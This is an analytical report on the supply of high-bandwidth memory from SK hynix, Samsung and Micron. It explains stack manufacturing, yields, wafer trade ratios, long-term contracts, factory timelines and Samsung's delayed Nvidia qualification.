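# SK hynix, Samsung and Micron: high-bandwidth memory supply and the limits of AI growth

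## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why is it hard to make more of it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of DRAM chips that sits beside a processor, so that data moves between the two very fast. DRAM is the fast working memory of computers and phones. Factories make it on silicon wafers, thin discs that they later cut into chips. Most of it is conventional DRAM, which comes as ordinary chips or modules, such as the DDR5 in a PC. HBM goes mainly into AI accelerators, the processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. All the leading accelerators for generative AI depend on HBM (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025), so its supply helps determine how many accelerators the world can build.

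SK hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). The shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix since then. The investment bank Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The same three companies dominate DRAM as a whole. The research firm TrendForce put their third-quarter shares of all DRAM revenue at 37.8% for Samsung, 28.7% for SK hynix and 20.6% for Micron, as reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). This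 overlap matters because HBM and conventional DRAM compete for the same wafers.

### How a stack is built

An HBM chip is first made much like any other DRAM chip. The maker then takes the extra step of etching narrow holes into the wafer and filling them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals from each chip to the one above. Next, the maker glues the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds its back until the buried ends of the vias show, and adds tiny solder bumps to both faces. Only the top chip of a stack needs no vias, since nothing sits above it. Patel and colleagues named the tools for making vias as the main bottleneck in converting a conventional DRAM line to HBM, so the industry now quotes HBM capacity as via capacity.

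A machine then stacks 8, 12 or 16 of the thinned chips on a base die, the bottom chip that connects the stack to the processor. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, and Patel and colleagues say a bonding machine must be accurate to a few micrometres or better. As of 2025, Samsung and Micron bonded each layer separately with heat and pressure. SK hynix melted all the joints in a stack at once and filled the gaps with a moulding compound. This method is faster and sheds heat better.

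The finished stack then goes through advanced packaging, which joins the processor and HBM stacks into one component. An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, too many for a circuit board, so the two sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon or organic material with very fine wiring. Space is limited because the stacks have to touch the edge of the processor, and other connections already take up two of its four edges. The way to add memory without using more edge is to make the stacks taller.

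Bandwidth is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line, and HBM gets most of its advantage from having many lines. HBM4, the sixth generation, has 2,048 data lines, about twice as many as HBM3E, the fifth. The industry standards body JEDEC set a speed of up to 8 gigabits per second for each line, which gives a stack about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s). Micron runs its lines at over 11 gigabits per second and so gets more than 2.8 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin*.

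Capacity has increased less than bandwidth from HBM3E to HBM4. An HBM3E stack holds 24 gigabytes (GB) with 8 layers or 36 GB with 12, and transfers a little over 1.2 TB/s, according to the design-software vendor Siemens (2026). Micron's 12-layer HBM4 also holds 36 GB. The HBM4 standard allows up to 64 GB, but that requires 16 layers of denser chips. The first generation of HBM, launched in 2014, held 1 GB per stack and transferred 128 GB/s, according to The Next Platform's *We Can't Get Enough HBM, Or Stack It Up High Enough*.

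Each AI accelerator uses several stacks of HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has eight 12-layer stacks of HBM3E, with a total capacity of 288 GB and bandwidth of 8 TB/s. Its successor, Rubin, has the same capacity and number of stacks and layers but uses HBM4, and Nvidia lists its total bandwidth as up to 22 TB/s. Both accelerators therefore contain 96 DRAM chips, not counting the base dies. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron engineer Raghu Sriramaneni described a similar package, with two GPU chips and eight 12-layer HBM4 stacks, in which memory made up roughly 90% of the silicon area (TrendForce, *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens*, 2026).

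### Why AI needs the bandwidth

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from HBM. It also has to read the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far and grows with every token. The arithmetic on each number is quick, so the accelerator spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

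Here is an illustration with round numbers. Suppose a model reads 100 GB of weights for every token, on an accelerator with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth:

100 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 0.0125 seconds

Each token therefore takes at least 12.5 milliseconds, and one user gets at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the processor can calculate. If the conversation has also built up a 20 GB cache, the minimum time rises to 15 milliseconds and the maximum speed falls to about 67 tokens a second. At Rubin's 22 TB/s, reading the original 100 GB would take about 4.5 milliseconds, allowing up to 220 tokens a second. Micron said in its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (March 2024) that its HBM3E had more than 20 times the bandwidth of a standard server module of DDR5, a conventional type of DRAM. With a twentieth of the bandwidth, the original limit of 80 tokens a second would fall to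 four.

This calculation leaves out some ways around the limit. An operator can serve many users from a single reading of the weights, which raises the machine's total output but not the speed any one user sees. Operators can also spread a model over several accelerators and read from all their stacks at once, which increases speed but requires more HBM. Every user needs a separate cache, however, which limits the gains from sharing. Patel and colleagues note that long reasoning tasks have pushed operators towards serving fewer users at a time, which worsens their economics.

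Nvidia describes token generation as limited by the memory subsystem. Nvidia sells products meant to address this limit, but the arithmetic supports the claim independently. Sriramaneni estimates that accelerators' computing performance grows roughly threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold, so the gap between them is widening.

### Why so many stacks fail

Yield is the share of manufactured chips or stacks that work. Stacking lowers yield because a stack works only if every layer in it works. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of layers. The middle column below shows this chance, and the last column shows the chance if the rate per layer falls to 97%.

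| Layers in the stack | Working stacks at 99% per layer | Working stacks at 97% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 78% |
| 12 | 89% | 69% |
| 16 | 85% | 61% |

If the yield of each layer falls by two percentage points, the yield of a 12-layer stack falls by about twenty. When a stack fails, its good chips are lost too, because the maker cannot readily separate and reuse them.

The real numbers look closer to the last column. *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) reported that in July 2026 some in the industry put Samsung's HBM4 yield at about 70%, after several months of mass production. If all the losses came from stacking 12 layers, that would mean about 97% per layer. The 70% figure is an outside estimate, and nobody has said which losses it counts. The same report put the yield of the DRAM chips in the stack above 80%. At 80%, a maker that stacked 12 untested chips would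 get a working stack about 7% of the time (0.8 to the twelfth power), so each chip has to pass a test before it is stacked.

Multiplying the yields of individual layers probably overestimates the yield of taller stacks. Patel and colleagues point out that small flaws add up, so a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer can become a fault after several more. Height is also limited, because the top of the stack has to be level with the processor next to it. JEDEC relaxed the limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, but a 16-layer stack still has to fit all its DRAM chips, the base die and the gaps between them within that height. This requires thinner chips, which warp and break more easily. Heat is also hard to remove, because the bottom of the stack generates the most and the cooling is at the top, so the heat has to travel through every layer.

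These difficulties also slow production. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM took one and a half to two months longer to produce than DDR5, according to TweakTown.

Even a working stack must pass qualification, the set of tests that a customer such as Nvidia runs on a memory product before buying it in volume for a given accelerator. Makers must repeat the tests for each new generation of HBM, and often for each new accelerator. A maker that fails can be left with a large amount of memory that its largest customer will not buy. SK hynix warned investors of this risk in the filing for its 2026 US share listing, according to Converge Digest, saying that the tests can be lengthy and that the risk is greatest when customers change platforms. Samsung's HBM3E went a long time without passing. Customers have reason to be strict. Micron cited data from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in which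 HBM failures caused about 17% of the unplanned interruptions.

### Three wafers for one

Even with perfect yields, HBM would need more wafer area than conventional DRAM to supply the same number of bits. The industry calls the ratio between the two areas the trade ratio. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave the usual figure in the company's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (June 2024), saying that across the industry HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 made on the same generation of manufacturing process. Mehrotra expected the ratio to be even higher for HBM4.

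Micron's three-to-one ratio is partly due to chip size, because the vias take up room. TrendForce's 2024 comparison found that HBM chips were 35% to 45% larger than DDR5 chips of the same capacity, with yields 20% to 30% lower. Together, these figures give a ratio of roughly 1.7 to 2.1, well short of three. Patel and colleagues found a wider density gap between two SK hynix products, with DDR4 storing 85% more bits per square millimetre than HBM3. With the same yield losses, that gives a ratio of roughly 2.3 to 2.6. Micron did not publish a breakdown, so three to one is best taken as a manufacturer's round number, though a plausible one.

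It is less clear whether the ratio has risen since then. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) explained that HBM4 has larger chips because its extra data lines need room, yet Sriramaneni was still saying "roughly three times" in August 2026. Samsung expects the ratio to rise with the next generations. On its earnings call of October 29, 2026, it said that HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger chips and many more metal layers, the levels of wiring that a factory lays down one after another. Samsung also said the higher ratio would continue to limit how much memory the industry can supply, as 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*. Micron and Samsung both profit when buyers believe that memory will stay scarce, but larger chips do mean fewer chips per wafer, regardless of what either company says.

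If a factory that makes 100 wafers of conventional DRAM switches 20 of them to HBM, its output of conventional DRAM falls by 20%. At a ratio of three to one, the 20 HBM wafers hold as many bits as about 6.7 conventional wafers. The factory's total output of bits therefore falls by about 13%, from the equivalent of 100 conventional wafers to 86.7, even though it processes as many wafers as before. At four to one, the total would fall by 15%.

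If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of conventional DRAM, the 288 GB of HBM in one Rubin accelerator takes as much wafer area as 864 GB of conventional DRAM, enough for 54 PCs with 16 GB each.

Unless memory makers process more wafers, making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and PCs. Micron told investors in 2024 that the growth of HBM would constrain the supply of its other products and keep DRAM supply tight in all its markets. New factories could allow the makers to produce more HBM without making less of other memory, but they take years to build.

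By late 2026 the shortage was clearly visible in memory prices. Third-quarter DRAM revenue was nearly five times what it had been a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). HBM does not fully explain the increase. Its revenue almost doubled, but revenue from DDR memory rose by 500% and from LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, by nearly 400%, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell. Counterpoint also pointed to demand from the ordinary server processors that AI agents rely on. AI data centres used to install one of these for every four GPUs and now install one for every two, and in Nvidia's newest racks each processor comes with 1.5 TB of conventional DRAM.

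Manufacturers can also shift wafers from HBM back to conventional DRAM. According to TrendForce, SK hynix did this with some of its capacity in 2026, when qualification of its HBM4 was delayed. That gave little relief to people buying a phone or a laptop. On December 1 TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. It expected the increases to slow, partly because PC and phone makers were struggling to absorb any more.

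## What do the makers mean by "sold out", and how much capacity are they adding?

When a memory maker says its HBM is "sold out" for a given year, it means customers have reserved all the HBM it plans to make that year. They may not have agreed on a price yet, and the maker can still change its plans. Since 2024, the makers have extended these claims to more years and more products, but only part of the supply is under signed contract.

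On March 20, 2024, Micron said that its HBM was sold out for 2024 and that it had already allocated the "overwhelming majority" of its 2025 supply. At a press conference on May 2, SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that its HBM chips had "already sold out for this year and are almost sold out for 2025", according to KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM chip orders fully booked; 12-layer HBM3E in Q3* (2024). Kwak also expected demand for AI memory to grow about 60% a year in the medium to long term (Lim, 2024, *AI boom still running hot*). On June 26, Micron said that its HBM was now sold out for both years and that it had contracted prices for most of its 2025 supply.

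Micron had very little HBM to sell at the time. HBM3E brought in over $100 million in the quarter to May 2024, roughly 1.5% of the company's revenue. The orders do seem to have turned into sales. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put combined revenue from HBM and two kinds of server memory at $10 billion for the year, more than five times the previous year's figure. On December 17, 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) announced agreements on price and volume for all of its 2026 HBM, including HBM4.

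By autumn 2026 the makers were talking about conventional DRAM as well as HBM, and SK hynix was looking three years ahead.

| Company and date | What it said about supply | Long-term agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, September 30 | Customers have committed to over 75% of 2027 output | 26 signed, with about $150 billion of contracted future revenue |
| SK hynix, October 28 | DRAM and HBM "effectively" sold out through 2029 | Signed with 14 customers, for over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity |
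| Samsung, October 29 | 2027 HBM sold out at target prices | Signed with 10 customers, in talks with 10 more |

SK hynix's claim extends furthest, to 2029, but much of it rests on deals that customers have not signed. The company counted demand it was discussing with customers as well as volumes already under contract (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). It plans to keep about half its capacity under contract and use the rest to respond to the market (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*). A buyer without a contract may therefore still get memory from SK hynix in 2028, at the price at that time. The claim is firmer for HBM in 2027, because SK hynix has finished negotiating volumes and prices for that year.

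Samsung's "sold out" statement covers only its 2027 HBM. The company said customers were still asking for more after it had sold the whole supply, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). Samsung wants long-term agreements to cover 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity. Micron said only that it had agreements for most of its 2027 HBM supply, according to *美光电话会* (鲍). Most of its negotiations were already about 2028.

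### How much HBM the makers choose to make

A sold-out maker may still be able to produce more HBM, because "sold out" refers to planned output and the maker decides how many of its wafers go to HBM. Micron deliberately keeps its share of the HBM market close to its share of the whole DRAM market. Mehrotra told analysts on a June 24, 2026 call that this lets Micron keep supplying its customers in other markets, according to the transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*.

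Profit also affects how the makers split production between HBM and conventional DRAM, since they can favour whichever pays better within the limits of their contracts and equipment. Conventional DRAM became so expensive in 2026 that Micron earned a lower gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) on HBM than on conventional DRAM. Micron told investors in September that much higher HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap.

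Total capacity is also partly the makers' choice. In June 2024, when its HBM was sold out through 2025, Micron still expected to end its fiscal year with wafer capacity a low double-digit percentage below its 2022 peak. After a bad 2023 for the industry, Micron promised "discipline" on supply and capital spending, and told investors that tight supply would help restore the profits it needed to pay for expansion. The sold-out statements are good evidence that customers wanted more memory than the makers planned to produce, but weaker evidence that the makers could not have planned for more.

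### Deposits and take-or-pay contracts

Memory has long gone through booms and busts in which prices rise, makers build too much capacity, and prices collapse, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*. Orders that buyers can later reduce make this worse, because a buyer who fears a shortage can order more than it needs. In 2024 Micron saw PC and phone makers building up extra stocks, partly because they expected supply to be tight. Lim recalls that the pandemic chip shortage ended when demand fell and manufacturers found they had stockpiled too much.

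The new contracts move some of this risk to the buyer. Micron's are take-or-pay agreements, which require customers to pay for an agreed volume even if they no longer want the memory. They typically run five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, though those with carmakers generally run three.

The largest contracts keep prices for existing products within a range. The ceiling is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The floor is high enough to give Micron a better gross margin than in any quarter of a past cycle. On the June call, Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen put the previous peak margin at about 62% and estimated that a similar margin would now mean a price of around $700 for a 64 GB server module that was selling for $1,500. Mehrotra would not discuss specific prices but said margins at the floor would be well above the old peak. Even so, prices may still have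 room to fall a long way before they reach the floor.

Customers also made $22 billion in financial commitments under the first 16 agreements, with about $18 billion in cash deposits and the rest in letters of credit, which are bank guarantees. By September the total had risen to $32 billion for 26 agreements. Micron can spend the cash as it likes but has to return it, mostly in the second half of each contract. Its chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, said the deposits were not prepayments for memory, so they work more like loans.

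It is less clear whether customers who pull out lose their deposits. Lichtenberg wrote that they do, but when Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked about this on the call, Murphy said only that the deposits reflected a binding agreement and a shared commitment to carry it out.

The $150 billion of contracted revenue is a minimum. Micron calculates it from the lowest volumes and prices the contracts allow, and leaves out contracts without set prices. Spread over the period to the end of 2030, it comes to about $35 billion a year. Micron's revenue was $54.2 billion in its latest quarter, so the guaranteed amount is about a sixth of its current annual rate. Timothy Arcuri of UBS raised the same point in June, when the figure was $100 billion, and Mehrotra replied that actual revenue would be much higher.

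In September, Micron expected its agreements to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. The gap between that share and a sixth depends on prices staying high and customers buying more than the minimum. The contracts also include NAND flash, the memory used for storage, so the $150 billion does not measure HBM orders.

SK hynix has similar arrangements. Its contract prices follow the market within a range agreed with the customer, and it takes deposits to make sure customers order what they planned to buy. The contracts usually last five years, and some customers have asked for longer ones.

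Buyers get a secure supply and, in many cases, a price ceiling. Lichtenberg says Micron accepted ceilings partly because its biggest customers pushed back against rising prices. Later customers have had to pay more because Micron now negotiates new prices from the higher market level. Micron (2026) told investors that the agreements would make its results more durable and predictable.

The makers have not yet had to enforce these contracts in a downturn. Brian Chin, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, thought the contracts could soften future slumps but still listed too much new capacity among the risks. If market prices fell far below the floor, customers would have a strong reason to ask for new terms, and Micron would want to keep selling to them. The $32 billion in deposits and guarantees is a serious commitment, but it equals about a fifth of the minimum revenue under contract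 and would not cover the full loss if many customers stopped buying.

### From building shell to finished memory

A new memory factory begins with permits, a power supply and a building shell. The builder then fits out the clean room, a dust-free space that must be ready before chip-making equipment can be installed. Once the equipment is running, the factory produces its first wafers, but it needs more time to raise yields and volume. Micron says a new factory usually contributes significantly several quarters after its first output. HBM must also be stacked and qualified before it can go into an accelerator.

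Construction takes up much of this time. Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026 and expects the first wafers in 2030. On the June call, Mehrotra blamed slow construction around the world, a shortage of skilled building workers, complex permits and the need for more energy infrastructure. Micron had already warned in December 2025 that clean rooms were taking longer to build.

The dates for Micron's American factories have changed since 2024:

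| Factory | Earlier schedule | Schedule in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, first | Meaningful output in fiscal 2027 at the earliest (June 2024) | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second | In operation by the end of 2028 (December 2025) | First wafers in late 2028 |
| New York, first | Output in fiscal 2028 or later (June 2024) | First wafers in 2030 |

In December 2025 Micron described the first Idaho factory as ahead of schedule, because it now expected the first wafers in the middle of 2027 rather than the second half. But the factory looks late against the June 2024 schedule. Micron's fiscal 2027 ends around the start of September 2027, only a few months after those first wafers, so meaningful output probably won't come until fiscal 2028. The New York factory has slipped further. The dates Micron gave in 2024 were the earliest possible ones, not firm commitments, but anyone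 who planned around them would have expected more memory by 2028 than these sites now seem likely to supply.

A maker can save time by starting with an existing building or site. Micron bought a site in Tongluo, Taiwan, with a 300,000-square-foot factory, and expects meaningful shipments from it in mid-2027. It has also started building a second clean room of similar size there. In April 2024, SK hynix announced M15X, a 20 trillion won DRAM plant for HBM, on a site in Cheongju, South Korea, originally meant for NAND. The plant should reach full capacity at the end of 2026, less than three years after the announcement.

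The makers are also adding packaging plants, which can raise HBM output only if there are enough DRAM chips to stack. Micron expects first output from its HBM packaging plant in Singapore in early 2027. In April 2024, SK hynix announced a $3.87 billion packaging plant in Indiana with an HBM line and a research centre.

SK hynix's next large projects are a group of factories in Yongin and a factory in Cheongju called M17. The company is bringing forward work on the building shells but will open the clean rooms in stages. It will install equipment and increase production according to demand. This gets the slow construction work done early without committing SK hynix to filling the buildings. Customers could get more memory sooner if demand holds up, but SK hynix could also leave clean rooms empty to protect prices. Micron said in 2024 that it would also time equipment purchases for Idaho and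 New York to match demand. Actual output may therefore be lower than the announced factories could produce.

### What the extra spending can buy

All three companies are spending heavily. SK hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion won in 2025 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung plans to put 76.8 trillion won into its chip division in 2026, but besides memory, that also covers making chips for other companies under contract. Micron's capital spending was about $8 billion in fiscal 2024, and in June 2026 the company projected about $27 billion for fiscal 2026. It expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, mostly because it is building more factories.

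Samsung argues that even a large increase in industry spending in 2027 will add little to the industry's bit output in 2028. On its October 29 call, it cited the long wait between starting a factory and producing wafers, as 권 reported. Micron's schedule supports this for new buildings. Its second Idaho factory was due to start construction in 2026 and will not produce wafers until late 2028. The argument is weaker where a clean room already exists or is nearly ready, since equipment bought in 2027 could produce memory there in 2028. In June, Micron expected industry supply to improve gradually in 2028.

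The makers do not seem to be short of money. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, about twice its minimum spending on capacity for the whole year. It plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, although much of that comes from gains on its stake in Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory. Micron intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. Even with more money, construction and training builders would take time, but these companies could afford to start more factories for the 2030s if they were willing to risk another glut.

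### How long the makers expect the shortage to last

The makers have repeatedly pushed back when they expect supply to catch up. In December 2025 Micron expected the market to stay tight beyond 2026, and by June 2026 it expected this to last beyond 2027. In September it forecast that both 2027 and 2028 would be tighter than 2026, and it could not see when supply and demand would balance, even with all the clean rooms the industry was planning. Samsung expects tight supply to continue in 2028, citing market research firms. SK hynix says the shortage could last through 2030, according to Ganglani.

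These forecasts help the companies sell, because customers who expect years of shortage are more likely to sign long contracts at high prices. But at least one earlier forecast was too low. In December 2025 Micron predicted that the HBM market would grow about 40% a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, which implies about $49 billion for 2026. Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 amount to an annual rate of $65 billion for Samsung and SK hynix alone.

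Supply forecasts are easier to check than demand forecasts. Micron's first Idaho factory and its Taiwan site will add little before mid-2027, and SK hynix's M15X factory will be full by then. Any large easing of the shortage before 2028 would probably have to come from better yields, denser chips or weaker demand.

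## Why did Samsung fail Nvidia's tests, and how far has it recovered?

Samsung makes more DRAM than any other company, but from 2023 until September 2025 it could not get its HBM approved for Nvidia's leading accelerators. The most likely reason is that the DRAM chips in its stacks produced too much heat, though neither company has confirmed this. Samsung's HBM sales recovered strongly in 2026, but it is less clear how much of that came from Nvidia.

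### Two years of tests

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that Samsung supplied the first HBM Nvidia ever used. But SK hynix became Nvidia's main supplier of HBM3, the fourth generation, in June 2022, and Samsung was still trying to qualify its own HBM3 two years later.

In May 2024, three people briefed on the tests blamed heat and power consumption problems in both HBM3 and HBM3E, according to Reuters' *Samsung's HBM chips failing Nvidia tests due to heat, power problems* (2024). Two of them said Samsung's 8-layer and 12-layer HBM3E had failed a test in April. A month earlier, Huang had written "Jensen approved" on a placard for the 12-layer product at Samsung's conference booth.

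Samsung denied that its chips had failed because of heat or power use, and said the tests were on schedule. In June, Huang confirmed the delay, saying the product needed more engineering work, but he did not confirm the cause. He dismissed the Reuters account, saying "There's no story there", as Fortune (2024) reported.

Nvidia cleared Samsung's HBM3 in July 2024, but at first only for the H20, a less powerful GPU designed for China under US export controls (The Japan Times, 2024). HBM3E took longer. Samsung had aimed to start mass production in the second quarter of 2024 but started in the third. In October it said that HBM3E sales to a major customer were "delayed relative to our expectations" (Daily Sabah). Jun Young-hyun, who had taken over the chip division in May, published an apology to customers, investors and employees for the company's results (McKenna, 2024, *Samsung apologizes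 to investors over weak Q3 guidance, poor chip performance*).

In January 2025 Huang told reporters that Samsung had to "engineer a new design", but said he was completely confident it would succeed. Until then, industry observers had mostly suspected that the chips were a poor fit for Nvidia's specifications, not that they were faulty, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung will achieve HBM chip supply goal, but needs new design* (2025). Later that month Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had approved Samsung's 8-layer HBM3E, again for processors meant for China.

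The 12-layer version reportedly failed for a third time in June 2025. It had passed a test of the bare chips in May, according to one Korean outlet, but still had to pass as a complete package (TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025)).

In September 2025 several Korean newspapers reported that Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E had passed Nvidia's tests, 19 months after Samsung finished developing it. Another, Aju News, reported that Samsung had completed only an internal rehearsal and was still waiting for Nvidia's approval. The companies' statements in October fit the first account better, though neither mentioned the 12-layer version. Samsung (2025) said it was selling HBM3E to "all related customers", and Nvidia described a "key supply collaboration" with Samsung on HBM3E and HBM4.

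Nvidia's approval came too late to bring Samsung much business. Samsung was the third supplier to qualify, so its first shipments were likely to be small, according to RCR Wireless' *Samsung secures Nvidia approval for HBM3E chips*. It had been mass-producing HBM3E for about a year by then and had sold some to AMD and Broadcom, two American chip designers, but before approval none could go into Nvidia's best accelerators. Factory capacity for memory adds to the supply of an accelerator only once its maker has approved that memory.

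### The DRAM or the bonding?

The best-supported explanation is the design of Samsung's DRAM chips. Makers label successive generations of their DRAM manufacturing process 1a, 1b and 1c, and Samsung built its HBM3E on 1a. After meeting Nvidia's leaders in early 2025, Jun reportedly ordered engineers to rework the 1a chip to deal with the heat, and the 12-layer stack then passed. TrendForce's *Samsung 12H HBM3e Reportedly Clears NVIDIA Tests After 18-Month Setback* (2025) summarised this account from the Korean Economic Daily. The account is consistent with Huang's call for a new design and with what Reuters' sources had said a year earlier.

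Analysts also thought Nvidia approved the product partly because it wanted more suppliers, which could mean the redesign mattered less than it seems. But Nvidia had wanted another supplier all along. Reuters' sources said in 2024 that GPU makers hoped Samsung would succeed and weaken SK hynix's pricing power. Nvidia therefore had a strong incentive to approve Samsung's memory and is unlikely to have rejected it for trivial reasons.

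The other suspected cause is the thin non-conductive film that Samsung places between its layers, where SK hynix uses a liquid moulding compound. According to Yang (2024), in *Samsung to use tech favored by SK Hynix*, film keeps the gaps between chips small, but the adhesive causes more trouble as the number of layers rises. SK hynix adopted its moulding method for HBM2E in 2019 and says a later version can stack chips that are 40% thinner without warping.

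Analysts told Yang that Samsung's HBM3 yield was about 10% to 20%, compared with 60% to 70% at SK hynix. Samsung rejected the estimate and said its yield was stable. At the midpoints of those ranges, SK hynix would get more than four working stacks for each one Samsung got from the same number of attempts. If every loss came from stacking eight layers, the success rate per layer would be about 79% at Samsung and 95% at SK hynix.

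Yang's sources also said that Samsung had ordered moulding equipment. Samsung denied this, telling Quartz that it did not use the method or plan to.

Samsung's bonding method explains its low yields better than it explains the failed tests. Micron also bonds its layers with heat and pressure, yet Nvidia accepted Micron's HBM3E. Samsung passed in 2025 after changing the DRAM, apparently while still bonding with film. The film could still have contributed to the earlier failures, because it carries heat away less well than moulding compound.

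Other explanations were organisational. Analysts told Reuters that SK hynix had put far more time and money into HBM than Samsung over the previous decade, though Samsung said it had invested continuously since 2015. In an August 2024 memo, Jun warned staff of a "vicious cycle" unless the division changed its workplace culture, according to Lee (2024). These may help explain why the problem lasted so long, but they do not identify the fault.

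Micron started late but avoided a long delay. In February 2024 it announced that Nvidia would use its HBM3E in the H200, a leading accelerator at the time. Its early sales were small, but it had entered a market that was still closed to Samsung, a much larger rival.

| Product | SK hynix | Micron | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | Supplied Nvidia from June 2022 | — | Cleared for the H20 in July 2024 |
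| First HBM3E | Reportedly supplied Nvidia from March 2024 | Announced for Nvidia's H200 in February 2024 | Reportedly cleared for China-market processors by January 2025 |
| 12-layer HBM3E | Mass production from September 2024 | Mass production from early 2025 | Reportedly cleared by Nvidia in September 2025 |

### A new design for HBM4

For HBM4, Samsung changed both the DRAM and the base die. It moved the DRAM to the 1c process, while SK hynix and Micron used the older 1b. It also chose to make the base die in its own factories on a 4-nanometre process, which is more advanced than the 7 or 8 nanometres the industry had expected. The 4-nanometre process costs much more but performs better and uses less power, according to KED Global's *Samsung to mass-produce HBM4 on 4 nm foundry process*. SK hynix instead formed an alliance with TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker.

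Samsung was already behind when it took the risk of relying on a newer DRAM process, which could make its memory faster. In 2025 Nvidia asked suppliers for HBM4 that ran at 10 gigabits per second on each data line, above the industry standard of 8. Samsung says its HBM4 reaches 11.7 gigabits per second and is about 40% more power-efficient than its previous generation (조, 2026, *삼성전자, HBM4 매출 '10억불 고지' 선점...엔비디아 점유율 확대*). At that speed, a stack with 2,048 data lines transfers about 3 terabytes per second.

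Samsung made its first volume shipment on February 12, 2026, and describes it as the first in the world. The shipment was later than planned, as Samsung had been aiming for mass production in the second half of 2025 (TrendForce (2025)). In October 2026 Samsung said the yield of the base die was among the best ever for its contract chipmaking business, even though production was at an early stage. That statement does not cover the DRAM or the stacking, where most of the difficulty lies.

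### Strong sales, but to whom?

Samsung's HBM4 revenue passed $1 billion in June 2026, about four months after the first shipment, and 조 reported that Samsung was rapidly gaining market share, mainly at Nvidia. But three weeks later the Korean outlet Dealsite cited industry sources who said Nvidia had not placed a volume order and had paid only for evaluation samples (Wang, 2026, *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*).

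The revenue figure and Dealsite's account could both be right if most of the $1 billion came from other customers, such as AMD, which had named Samsung a preferred HBM4 supplier in March. But the two reports conflict on Nvidia, and both rely on unnamed industry sources.

Wang (2026) reports in *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five* that Nvidia was also not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first half of 2026. This is weak support for Dealsite, because a large HBM customer could easily fall outside the top five. Samsung also sells phones, displays and a great deal of conventional memory. Even in the third quarter, when HBM sales were much higher, Bernstein's estimate of Samsung's HBM revenue was no more than about a tenth of its memory revenue.

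There is much better evidence that Samsung's total HBM sales have grown. Its share of HBM revenue rose from 21% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the second, according to Counterpoint figures reported by Jie. SK hynix's share was 50% in the second quarter, down from 64% a year earlier, and Micron's fell from 21% to 18% in one quarter. In the third quarter, Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled and made up about 60% of its HBM revenue.

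Applying that 60% to Bernstein's estimate of $8.7 billion gives about $5.2 billion of HBM4 revenue in the third quarter. If revenue more than tripled, the second-quarter figure was below about $1.7 billion. That is consistent with 조's June report that cumulative sales would probably reach $1.2 billion by the end of that month.

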